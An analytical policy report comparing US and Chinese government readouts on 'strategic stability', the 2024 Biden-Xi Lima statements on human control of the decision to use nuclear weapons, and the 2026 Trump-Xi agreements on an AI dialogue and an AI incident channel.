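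It is less clear that Washington has put the word "respect" in writing. Yew reports that both leaders agreed to add it. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026) also reports an agreement, reached over tea at the White House on 25 September, but the word appears there in Xi's remarks. Trump's reported remarks call the visit constructive and very successful and don't mention "respect". The White House titled its own fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China*, keeping the American terms "fair" and "reciprocal" but not China's "respect". The title doesn't show what Trump agreed to in the meeting, but so far the evidence that Washington adopted "respect" is much weaker than the evidence that Beijing did.

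Beijing also gave something up by adopting the American words "fairness" and "reciprocity". In *Strategic stability needs a shared meaning* (Beijing Review, July 2026), the Chinese scholars Wang Peng and Long Yushuai had objected to both. They wrote that American officials invoke "fairness" when they accuse China of unfair subsidies and trade surpluses, and that "reciprocity" in Trump's vocabulary often means matching the other side's tariffs. They feared that the two words would turn a broad framework into a narrow trade bargain. Two months later, Beijing's own list included both words, preceded by "respect".

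### Does the shared phrase hide a disagreement?

Liu argues that the Beijing summit produced a "mutually useful ambiguity" that let Washington advertise deals while Beijing advertised a doctrine. American officials usually mean by strategic stability that rivals should reduce the risk of conflict. Chinese officials also mean that the United States should stop defining the relationship mainly as competition and should handle disputes within limits that Beijing finds acceptable. The difference is clearest on Taiwan, which Xi called the "most important issue" between the two countries in the Chinese readout. He warned that mishandling it could lead to "clashes and even conflicts". The American fact sheet did not mention Taiwan.

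The two governments look much closer on commercial terms. Gabriel Wildau, a China analyst quoted in Michigan Public's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026), found only "minor inconsistencies" between the May readouts on agriculture, tariffs and rare earths. This does not really contradict Liu, because the governments can agree on most of the deals and still disagree about their purpose.

Several analysts still see value in the ambiguous wording. The Carnegie Endowment expects the two governments to interpret the framework differently but considers Washington's acceptance of it significant. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Trump and Xi Take a First Step Toward Better Relations* calls the two sides' agreement on the phrase "notable and promising" but warns against overreacting to it. The vague wording let the two governments set up boards, schedule visits and start talks without forcing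 Trump to accept or reject China's position on Taiwan, as a precise text would have. He could hardly have accepted that position without a domestic political fight.

Problems arise later, when one side acts on its own reading. Wang Peng and Long, writing from the Chinese side, argue that embracing a formula selectively may preserve a minimum of common language for a while but risks creating new misunderstandings over time. They also argue that Washington will not simply adopt the Chinese reading, because it would have to accept limits on technology controls and show restraint on Taiwan and alliances, which runs against its current policies.

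Other Chinese readings are less demanding. Yu reports that some Chinese observers think the summit produced a "constructive ambiguity" and showed that Washington had begun to treat China as a peer. Chinese analysts generally think stability covers much more than nuclear weapons. Yu thinks both governments want a limited truce so that they can deal with problems at home, and that China also wants time to become technologically self-reliant. The Washington think tank CSIS reaches a similar view in *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* and adds that Beijing hopes the United States will press Taiwan to behave.

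Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Building a Relationship Based on Strategic Stability*, treat the formula as unfinished. They think it will become solid if the two countries improve their communication and crisis-management mechanisms and keep producing practical results. This reading is the easiest for Americans to accept because it lets them judge the formula by what the two governments do under it.

### Would an arms sale to Taiwan breach it?

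One case shows how far apart the meanings are. Suppose that the United States approves a large sale of anti-ship missiles to Taiwan.

| Meaning | What would count as a breach | Would the sale be one? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear sense | A step that threatens either side's ability to retaliate | No |
| White House formula of May 2026 | Unfair or one-sided treatment, mainly in trade | No |
| Wang Yi's account | Acting against the communiqués or China's core interests | Yes |

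The sale of anti-ship missiles fairly clearly does not affect strategic stability in the nuclear sense. The missiles cannot find or destroy China's nuclear forces, so the sale gives neither side a new reason to strike first. It might make an invasion of Taiwan less likely by increasing the losses China would expect, or more likely by persuading Beijing that its chances would worsen if it waited, and an invasion could lead to nuclear threats. But that reasoning is so loose that it would make almost any arms sale in Asia a question of strategic stability. A radar that helped the United States track Chinese missile launches would be harder to classify.

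In Beijing's view, the sale breaches the formula because it breaches the communiqués. In the 1982 communiqué, the United States said it did not seek a long-term policy of selling arms to Taiwan and intended to reduce its sales gradually. Washington can point out that President Reagan tied the reduction to China's continued commitment to a peaceful solution, and that the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 makes it American policy to provide Taiwan with defensive arms. Citing the communiqués therefore does not settle the dispute, because the two governments also read the 1982 communiqué differently.

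Trump's conduct makes the American position less firm than its texts suggest. Before the May summit, he said he would speak to Xi about arms sales to Taiwan. The Express Tribune (2026) describes this as a departure from Washington's historic insistence that it does not consult Beijing on its support for the island. Feifei Hung of the Asia Society Policy Institute, writing in DigiChina's forum, says the administration has used arms sales as leverage with China. Yu finds that the summit left the legal basis of American policy on Taiwan unchanged but may have led Chinese strategists to reassess whether Washington would accept the consequences of intervening directly.

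Once the two presidents bargain over a sale, they are treating it as part of the relationship, even if the White House leaves it out of its fact sheets. If Trump then approved a sale, the formula's wording would not settle whether he had broken a commitment. He could truthfully say that he had never promised in writing not to approve one, while Xi could say, with some justice, that Trump had known what the formula meant to Beijing when he accepted it.

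### What the ambiguity does to statements on AI

Chinese state media apply the political formula to AI. The Xinhua commentary presents AI, after trade, as another area where the two countries can put the formula into practice. It calls for them to use their respective strengths "rather than guard against each other" and to keep AI under human control. It does not mention early warning, missile submarines or nuclear command, where AI most directly affects strategic stability in the nuclear sense.

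This makes it easy to read too much into a summit text. The September list published by Xinhua includes both "strategic stability" and an AI Dialogue, but it does not show an agreement to discuss AI and nuclear risk, since its only reference to nuclear weapons is that Iran should not develop them. The Shenzhen declaration promises talks on nuclear risk but does not mention AI. The Lima affirmation of 2024 remains a better guide to AI and nuclear weapons than either, because it specifically covers the decision to use nuclear weapons.

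The wide meaning has an advantage for the AI talks because it lets American officials attend without conceding mutual vulnerability and Chinese officials attend without opening their nuclear forces to discussion. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), from a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, makes the related argument that the May meeting mattered for AI because it helped to develop a shared understanding on bottom lines and to sustain dialogue, even though it settled none of the existing differences.

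The same breadth exposes the talks to disputes that have little to do with AI safety. If strategic stability includes Taiwan, Beijing can respond to an arms sale by suspending AI talks, as it suspended arms-control talks in 2024, and present this as a defence of the formula. Chinese officials can also argue that American limits on advanced chips violate Wang Yi's "right to development". Fudan University's analysts already call chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI dialogues. Chinese negotiators may therefore raise export controls in talks that the Americans expected to be about dangerous models.

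The formula also changes what a promise of human control commits a government to. In the nuclear sense of strategic stability, one would test the promise against warning time and the ability to retaliate, and ask whether an officer can still question the machine with only minutes to decide. In the political sense, the promise mainly shows that two great powers share a responsible attitude, which a government can do with a sentence in a readout.

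An action plan could narrow the gap. Xinhua reported that the two sides agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November to draw one up for building the relationship, but gave no contents or deadline. The order of topics does not show whether the plan covers AI, because the accounts differ. Xinhua's English account puts the plan before Xi's remarks on trade, AI and Taiwan, while China Radio International's German-language *Xi Jinping* (2026) puts it after them.

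The plan seems less likely to cover nuclear risk. Xinhua's account of the two-way meeting does not mention it, and the presidents assigned it to a separate dialogue that includes Russia. If the two governments discuss AI under the plan and nuclear weapons in that dialogue, officials in each forum could treat AI in nuclear command as the other forum's responsibility.

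## What did Biden and Xi agree about nuclear weapons and AI in 2024?

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both endorsed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It was the first such statement by the two countries, and they issued it as parallel statements in their own readouts. Both governments put the sentence in a paragraph about AI, though the sentence itself does not contain the word "AI". American officials had wanted a broader statement, and it took them about a year to get this one.

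### What each government had said before

The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already committed the United States to human involvement in much more than the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France made a similar commitment in a joint paper that year. According to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* (2023), the paper promised human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on using nuclear weapons.

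The United States then tried to get other governments to adopt the commitment, with little success. The State Department included it in the February 2023 version of its Political Declaration, a voluntary code on military AI that any state could join, but removed it by November. Bonnie Jenkins, then the department's senior arms control official, said many governments had welcomed the passage but the subject needed much more discussion. She did not want it to become a "stumbling block" for states that might otherwise sign. By then 45 other countries had joined the declaration, but China had not.

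China had endorsed human control in more general terms in 2021, when, according to SIPRI (2026), it called at the United Nations for human control of "relevant weapon systems", a phrase that does not specify which systems are relevant. According to Breaking Defense, it also defined autonomous weapons unusually narrowly, as weapons that have no human oversight at all and that nobody can shut off. China could therefore support a ban on autonomous weapons while giving up little that any military would want to build.

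### Woodside produced a working group

In June 2023 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, suggested that the nuclear powers agree to keep "a human in the loop for command, control and deployment" of nuclear weapons, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. Biden and Xi met that November at Woodside, California. Four days earlier, the South China Morning Post's *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons*, by Patrick, Magnier and Wang, cited two unnamed sources who expected the presidents to pledge to ban AI from drones and other autonomous weapons and from the control of nuclear warheads.

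Other observers doubted there would be a pledge. The day before the summit, Bishop (2023) wrote in *Xi-Biden meeting expectations and propaganda preparations; Xi speeches to PLA*, "I would be shocked if they go so far as a pledge." He had heard that there might be a working group instead. Semafor's *U.S. and China will likely set up a channel for talks* reports his view that Beijing wanted such a group partly to complain about American technology controls.

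Bishop was right. Biden announced at Woodside only that experts from the two countries would meet to discuss the risks and safety of AI, and neither he nor the White House readout linked those talks to nuclear weapons. The newspaper's sources were wrong about drones and a year early about nuclear weapons. Even at Lima, the presidents affirmed a principle and did not announce a ban.

### A year of negotiation

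On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly invited China and Russia to declare that humans would keep control of nuclear weapons, according to GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*. China was not ready to do so, and in June Tarun Chhabra, who directed technology policy at the National Security Council, said that Beijing did not accept the American position that autonomous systems should have no part in any launch decision. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the Chinese side had rejected that position at the Geneva talks in May.

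In September, about 60 of the 100 countries at a summit in Seoul adopted a non-binding "blueprint for action" on military AI. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* reports that the blueprint called for human control and involvement in "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons. China did not sign, which led to headlines such as Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), but Xi agreed to the Lima sentence two months later.

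When a reporter in Lima asked whether the Chinese position had moved, Sullivan answered, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today," and left reporters to infer the rest (*On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). He later told PBS that the agreement had taken "nearly a year to negotiate". *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, an essay on the website of Asialink, an Australian university centre, reports that it took more than a year and gives two reasons for the delay: Chinese officials are sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so a bilateral deal would show a difference between Beijing and Moscow. All of these accounts come from the American side.

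The forum may explain better than the scope of the text why Xi accepted in November what his government had refused in September. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told Breaking Defense in 2023 that China's diplomacy on military AI aimed to counter American efforts to set global standards. By agreeing on a sentence with Biden, Xi could accept the principle without signing up to anyone else's code. Scope may also have mattered, since the Seoul text covered "all actions" and the Lima text covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But China had also rejected the position that Chhabra described in June, which was about launch decisions too.

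### The readouts side by side

The AI paragraph of the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) has two sentences on military matters. The first concerns nuclear weapons, and in the second the leaders stressed the need to think carefully about the risks and to "develop AI technology in the military field in a prudent and responsible manner".

China published several accounts of the meeting within a few hours. Its main English readout, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), is timestamped 08:28 on 17 November. Two Xinhua reporters, Han and Yang, wrote the Chinese-language version. At 09:55, the website of China's cabinet posted a two-sentence Xinhua item, *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024). At 12:04, the ministry posted a spokesperson's summary,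 *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024).

| Text | Human control of the nuclear decision | Prudent and responsible military AI | AI risk and safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House readout | Leaders "affirmed" the need | Yes | Yes |
| Main Chinese readout, in English | Leaders "stressed" the need | No | No |
| Main Chinese readout, in Chinese | One item in a list of points the leaders confirmed | No | No |
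| Xinhua short item | Leaders "stressed" the need; adds "instead of AI" | No | No |
| Chinese spokesperson's overview | Leaders "affirmed" the need | Yes | Yes |

All five texts include the point about nuclear weapons, which is good evidence that both governments accepted it. Only two include the sentence on military AI. China's main readout also omits the American wording on the risks and safety of AI systems, but keeps the less contentious phrases about international cooperation and "AI for good".

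The missing military sentence probably doesn't mean that Beijing rejected it. The spokesperson's overview lists it among the "common understandings achieved" at the meeting, and its key phrase seems to have come from China. *中国根据联大第 79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, China's later submission to the United Nations on military AI, says that the country's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative asked states, especially major powers, to take a "prudent and responsible" (慎重负责) attitude to the technology. Zhao said in 2023 that China often objects to the word "responsible" as politically charged, but it evidently objects less to the word in its own phrasing.

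The Chinese initiative covered both the development and use of military AI, but the Lima sentence dropped use and covers only development. An armed force could test a targeting system carefully, then use it recklessly, and still claim to have kept to the text.

The Chinese wording of the nuclear clause, 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定, is ambiguous in a way the English is not. It most naturally means the same as the English, that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it can also be read as "should uphold the decision that humans control the use of nuclear weapons", which would treat human control as an existing policy and apply it to their use as a whole. The ministry's own English translation follows the first reading, so the ambiguity matters only if a future government wants to exploit it.

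Xinhua's addition of "instead of AI" makes the sentence clearer but also narrower, since a reader might think that it excludes only AI. Without those words, the sentence requires human control whatever the alternative is, including a simple mechanical trigger. The addition appears in a short news item, so it carries less weight than the readouts.

### What the words cover and leave out

The sentence does not require either government to change anything. "Maintain" implies that humans already have control, and "the need to" expresses a principle rather than a promise to act. The sentence also leaves "human control" undefined, so it is unclear even whether the human must be able to overrule a machine's assessment.

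The phrase "the decision to use nuclear weapons" limits the agreement's scope the most. RSIS's *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* distinguishes that decision, which the two presidents addressed, from AI inside nuclear command, control and communications, which both countries have been exploring. The agreed wording is also narrower than the wordings China had turned down or stayed out of.

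| Text | What humans must control | Has China accepted it? |
|---|---|---|
| US-UK-French paper, 2022 | Actions critical to informing the decision and to carrying it out | No |
| Seoul blueprint, 2024 | "All actions" concerning nuclear use | No |
| Lima statements, 2024 | The decision | Yes |

The Lima text does not cover what happens before the decision, including the warnings and lists of options that AI can shape. AI is already used for some of this work. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission because they help it analyse vast streams of data. Daryl Kimball quotes this in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) and warns that faster operations could weaken human oversight of both nuclear decisions and the plans behind them.

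The text also does not cover what happens after the decision. The order must reach submarines, bombers and missile crews over networks that may use AI to route messages around damage or check that they are genuine. If that software blocked a real order or passed on a false one, a human would have controlled the decision but not the outcome. The word "executing" in the US-UK-French commitment covers this stage.

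The nuclear sentence also does not apply to attacks on nuclear forces with non-nuclear weapons. If an AI system found China's mobile missile launchers and directed ordinary precision missiles at them, the sentence would not cover the attack because nobody would have used a nuclear weapon, although Beijing could hardly ignore it. Only the request to develop military AI prudently comes close to covering this case.

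The Lima text also does not specify which human makes the decision. A president who gives a general or a submarine captain advance permission to launch still leaves the decision to a human. President Eisenhower gave some American commanders such permission in the 1950s. The phrase "sovereign decisions" in the US-UK-French text at least suggests national leaders, but the Lima text has no equivalent.

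### Three test cases

The Lima text clearly rules out a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself. If software detected an apparent attack and fired missiles without any person acting, neither government could call that human control. This scenario also worried the negotiators least. Sullivan told reporters in Lima that nobody was about to hand nuclear weapons to AI. He saw a longer-term danger that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might fail to agree on almost anything in this area.

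A leader who has five minutes and a single recommendation from a machine to launch would satisfy the Lima text, because the leader can refuse. But the leader may have no other source of information and no time to find one. The Lima text does not require an independent check, which raised the chance that an alarm was real from 9% to 65% in the illustrative warning system described earlier. The US-UK-French wording would be better here because it calls for human control and involvement in the actions that inform the decision, though an analyst who only glanced at the machine's recommendation before passing it on might satisfy even that.

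Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* notes that leaders may have days or weeks to deliberate in some situations and only minutes in others. They have the least time under launch on warning, where a country fires before incoming missiles arrive. The Pentagon says that China is making progress towards this capability, which it calls "early warning counterstrike", though the Arms Control Association notes that China's white paper stops short of confirming it. A Chinese leader prepared to absorb a first strike before retaliating would have longer to think. The Lima sentence could therefore describe quite different amounts of human control, depending on how China operates its forces.

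The Lima understanding is hardest to apply to an automatic retaliation system that a human switched on in advance. It is unclear whether a Chinese or American system of this kind would breach the understanding. The Soviet Union built one, known as Perimeter or "Dead Hand". According to The Washington Times, it can launch long-range missiles automatically if the country's leaders are dead or incapacitated, and it reportedly remains in use in Russia.

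A government that wanted such a system could argue that it complied because a human made the decision when turning the system on, and the machine only carried out a conditional order: launch if we are destroyed. It could add that someone could have turned the system off until then. China's narrow definition of an autonomous weapon, which excludes anything a person can shut down, would support this argument.

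The opposite argument seems stronger. "Maintain" suggests that control has to last until the weapons are used, and leaders who have died no longer have control. They cannot cancel the order if the sensors have mistaken an earthquake or an accident for a nuclear strike. If they made the decision months earlier, they also could not have considered who attacked, or why. Still, the published texts do not settle the point, and a government worried about losing its leaders in a first strike would have a motive to choose the reading that allows the system. The two countries would have to add a sentence to remove the ambiguity, for example one requiring a living person to confirm the order at the time of launch.

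### The pledge since January 2025

On the day of the Lima meeting, a reporter asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Donald Trump would implement the agreement. "No, obviously not," he said. Trump would take office two months later, and a new president can drop this kind of understanding without notice.

American law gives the principle some support that does not depend on the president. Under section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which became law a month after Lima, AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards. Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Ed Markey, the Democrats who wrote the section, say it also protects the principle of a human in the loop when the United States uses nuclear weapons. They say the country "already requires" this, but their own description uses the word "should", so the provision, which applies only to the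 United States, reads more like a statement of policy than a prohibition.

Lieu and Markey wrote to Trump on 15 September 2026, shortly before Xi's state visit, and asked him to obtain Xi's commitment to human control over nuclear launches. The Hitavada's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes, say US lawmakers* (2026) reports the letter. Their request was very close to what Xi had already told Biden, which suggests they did not think a two-year-old readout from another administration was enough.

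Neither the White House fact sheets of May and September 2026 nor the Shenzhen declaration repeats the 2024 Lima statement on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi did say in September that AI "must be kept under human control", which Lonergan reads as an echo of Lima. But Xi was talking about AI in general, and a principle that broad is harder to apply to a launch decision than the Lima statement.

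The Trump administration has not disowned the Lima sentence in these texts either. Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting may describe a broader agreement that replaces it. But according to The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026), he said only that humans should "always be involved" in military decisions, which is weaker than "control". Until one of the governments publishes a text, the Lima readouts remain the two countries' most exact wording on AI and nuclear weapons.

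### How much was it worth?

GZERO Media called the agreement "a big victory" for Biden because China had reportedly resisted nuclear arms talks of any kind for months. Sullivan more modestly called it a place to start. He distinguished nuclear risk reduction, which means practices that prevent mistakes and miscalculation, from arms control, which limits how many weapons a country has and where it puts them. The Lima agreement is a risk reduction measure and includes no arms control.

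The most common criticism is that the two leaders agreed to the obvious. Joe Wang, a former National Security Council staff member, predicted before the Woodside summit that any deal would be "low-hanging fruit" and that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree" not to let AI control nuclear weapons. The Asialink essay responds that there is no low-hanging fruit with the Chinese government. The record supports the essay. The State Department had to delete a similar commitment from its own declaration, and China rejected the idea in May and did not join the Seoul text in September. This shows only that the commitment was hard to get, since governments can spend a year bargaining over words that make little difference to how they run their forces.

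Some later descriptions make the agreement sound stronger than it was. Sullivan told PBS that the two countries had agreed to "ensure" that the decision to use nuclear weapons would never pass to AI. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* likewise says the presidents agreed that AI should never have the authority to start a nuclear launch, and counts this among the barriers to fully autonomous nuclear decisions. Neither readout contains the words "never" or "ensure". The essay argues more persuasively that political leaders have their own reasons, independent of the Lima agreement, to keep decisions about nuclear war for themselves.

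That argument also suggests that the sentence has changed so little because it protects the one decision leaders were least likely to hand over to AI. RSIS considers it unrealistic to expect the two countries to limit AI elsewhere in nuclear command given their current relations, even if both uphold the 2024 pledge. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) is more hopeful that AI and nuclear weapons could be an area for new agreements, but it also notes that governments have yet to make formal commitments against letting AI launch nuclear weapons. Sullivan's test for Lima was whether the two countries would "build from there". Two years later, they have not published a joint or matching text that extends human control to the warnings and advice a president receives before deciding.

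## What did the three Trump-Xi meetings of 2026 produce on AI?

A regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents are the two results on AI that both governments have put in writing. They came out of the Washington meeting in September. The evidence for the broadest commitment of the year, that no major military operation should start without a human involved, is what Scott Bessent told a television interviewer after the Shenzhen meeting in November.

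### Beijing, 13–15 May: an agreement to talk

Bessent was the first to describe the AI discussions in Beijing. In a CNBC interview on 14 May, during the summit, he said the two sides would set up a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful AI models, as Lawder reported for Reuters. Anthropic's Mythos model had recently exposed serious flaws in widely used software, and the US Treasury was working with the 11 largest American banks to make sure they patched those flaws. This helps explain why a Treasury secretary was discussing AI safety and talked about criminals and terrorists rather than armies.

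On the flight home from Beijing, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had discussed "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time" and had "talked about possibly working together" on them, according to The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*. Officials speaking on background mentioned a recurring dialogue on AI risk but gave no schedule. Autonomous weapons came up only in general terms, and the presidents signed nothing on AI.

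The main official texts do not mention AI. It is absent from the Chinese readout, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), and from foreign minister Wang Yi's long account of the outcomes a day later, *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026). Both list fields in which the two countries should have more exchanges, including health, agriculture, tourism and law enforcement. The White House fact sheet of 17 May also omits AI, although it is detailed enough to name yttrium and scandium and give the number of American beef plants regaining access to the Chinese market.

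The first government text came from Beijing on 19 May. Answering a question at a daily briefing, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to hold talks between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026) describes this as confirming what Bessent had already said, but Xinhua's report of Guo's answer mentions the talks and not a protocol or non-state actors. The protocol does not appear in the September agreement either.

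### New York, 20 September: an American proposal

Four months later, the two economic teams discussed AI in New York. A few days before the talks, Bessent had said he was open to discussing "shared risks", Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop*. The Chinese team spent about nine hours at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters, according to Caixin's *贝森特称美方提议建立中美AI安全通报机制 将提请峰会考虑* (2026). AI took up only part of that time, since the teams also had tariffs and a new Board of Trade to discuss. The Chinese participants Caixin names are Vice Premier He Lifeng, trade negotiator Li Chenggang and vice minister of finance Liao Min.

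Afterwards Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) reports that he compared AI to other cross-border activity and said it was very important for the "No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers" to become more transparent with each other. US trade representative Jamieson Greer said the AI talks had not covered export controls on chips.

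China was slower to describe the outcome. Xinhua reported only that the two sides had talked about AI issues, and by the next day Beijing had not said whether it accepted the US proposal, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, was already prematurely calling the alert system the "initial outcome" of the talks.

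Describing the New York talks on 24 September, the second day of Xi's state visit, China's commerce ministry spokesman listed several trade issues and said the two sides had reached "multiple points of consensus", Global Times reported. He mentioned the "first dialogue" on AI in a separate sentence, without mentioning any consensus.

### Washington, 23–25 September: the two texts compared

Some experts wrote about the summit before the AI agreement was announced. On 25 September, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), published by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, said the presidents had finished without a formal AI agreement. The White House posted its fact sheet late that night. Beijing did not comment immediately, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), and the English version of Xinhua's list is timestamped about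 ten hours after the American text. The think tank's description still holds in one sense, because the two governments issued separate announcements rather than a signed agreement.

The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American passage in full. The Chinese passage comes from the list that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Xinhua both published.

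| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Purpose | To "exchange views on risks and benefits" | The same words |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
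| Incident channel | They "agreed to establish" one for "SI incidents" | They "agree to establish" one for "AI incidents" |

The wording is so close that negotiators probably worked from a common draft. Other parts of the two announcements differ much more. For example, the White House reported that China planned to buy at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in each of the next two years, but the Chinese list does not mention coal.

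The difference in name could affect what the talks cover. In technical writing, "superintelligence" usually means AI that far exceeds human ability, which would exclude most of the software that armed forces use today. If a program that sorts radar data made a dangerous error, it would be an AI incident but not a superintelligence incident in that sense. The White House uses "super intelligence" as a replacement for "artificial intelligence", so for now the two names clearly cover the same technology. But a future official could use the difference to avoid reporting an incident.

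"Established" implies that the dialogue already exists, while "agree on the establishment" could mean that the governments still have to set it up. The Chinese text does not fully support the second reading, because it also refers to the "next" exchange, which implies an earlier one, presumably the New York session. Xinhua's English may also be a looser translation of the Chinese. The difference would matter if one government later said the talks could not begin until both had agreed on who would lead them or what they would cover.

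For the incident channel, by contrast, both texts have an agreement to establish something. Neither government said in September that the channel existed.

The two dates are easier to test. A session in October would have met the American deadline but not the Chinese one, while a session in mid-November would have met both, unless "by November" meant before the month began. A first session in December would miss both. The Korea Times took the American date to refer to the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen, which would make the "exchange" a conversation between leaders rather than a separate session of officials. Neither text specifies who should take part.

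Both texts are also weaker than what Bessent proposed five days earlier. A notification mechanism suggests that a government with a serious incident should tell the other, while a communication channel only gives it a way to do so. Bessent also limited his proposal to incidents that could affect national security, but the final texts do not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough and what each side would tell the other. Dropping the national security threshold broadens the channel on paper, but it also leaves each government free to decide that an incident does not qualify.

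The White House set a limit on the dialogue almost immediately. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, wrote on X that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In May, Guo had said the two countries should improve the governance of AI. The dialogue's agreed purpose, exchanging views, is closer to Kratsios's position than to Guo's.

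The White House also used China's word "respect" in the fact sheet, though not in the title. The Korea Times quotes the text as basing strategic stability on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity".

The planned memorandum between the two militaries might one day be useful in a crisis involving military AI, but the Chinese text does not link the memorandum to military AI. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) notes that the text was only a page long and light on detail.

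### Did Xi agree to say "super intelligence"?

Trump said on 25 September that Xi had agreed to call AI "Super Intelligence", according to webindia123's *Trump says Xi agreed to his "Super Intelligence" rebranding of AI* (2026). The White House fact sheet repeated the claim that both leaders had agreed to use the new name. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it sounds "fake", and he wants all American documents to use the new term.

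There is no sign in the Chinese texts that Beijing accepted the change. Xinhua was still using "AI" in its account of the Shenzhen meeting nearly two months later. Xi may have told Trump that he liked the name, or that he had no objection to Americans using it, and Trump could easily have described that polite reply as an "agreement". A promise that Chinese officials would use the name themselves is much harder to reconcile with what they have published since.

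The name matters little, but the White House recorded an agreement between the two leaders that China's own text does not confirm. Bessent's claim about military AI has even less support, since he made it in an interview.

### Shenzhen, 19 November: Xi's request and Bessent's claim

In the Chinese readout of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". He had made a similar point in Washington in September, though neither government included it in that month's texts. Xinhua's readout does not record a reply from Trump on AI or mention military operations, the AI Dialogue or the incident channel.

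The next day Bessent, back from Shenzhen, told CNBC that the presidents had reached an agreement on military AI, which he counted among the major achievements of Trump's trip. AsiaOne, which carries the Reuters report, quotes three versions of it:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

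Bessent was speaking from memory in an interview, and Reuters cites no document to support his account. Trump spoke only of guardrails. The presidents' Shenzhen declaration with Putin was an obvious place for a commitment on military AI, but it contains none.

The Chinese readout neither confirms nor contradicts Bessent's claim. Xinhua published the readout on the evening of 19 November, before Bessent spoke, so its drafters were not responding to him. The omission is also weak evidence against the claim. After the Beijing summit in May, neither the Chinese readout nor Wang Yi's briefing mentioned AI, but a few days later the foreign ministry confirmed the agreement to hold AI talks.

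Bessent's earlier statements about AI and China have a mixed record. In May he was right that AI was under discussion, but the protocol he said the two sides would set up never appeared in the published texts. In September his proposal for a notification mechanism became a communication channel, which both governments announced. Both times, China confirmed something looser than he had described. He also had a reason to play up AI after Shenzhen, because officials had said before the trip that it would bring no agreement on the Board of Trade's tariff cuts, and he gave no specifics from the trade discussion.

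Trump and Xi probably did talk about human control, since Xi's side reports that he raised it. Trump may have agreed with Xi's general remark, and Bessent may then have described that as an agreement about military operations. Or the two presidents may have discussed military operations specifically, and the Chinese drafters may have left that out. The published accounts do not show which happened.

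### How Bessent's account compares with the 2024 pledge

Bessent's account covers many more decisions than the Lima statements of 2024 but asks less of the human.

| Version | Decisions covered | Role of the human |
|---|---|---|
| Lima readouts, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | "Control" |
| Bessent, "any military decisions" | Every military decision that AI makes | "Involved" |
| Bessent, "major military actions" | Major actions, undefined | AI must not be "autonomous" |
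| Bessent, "launched" | The start of a major operation, undefined | "Involved" |

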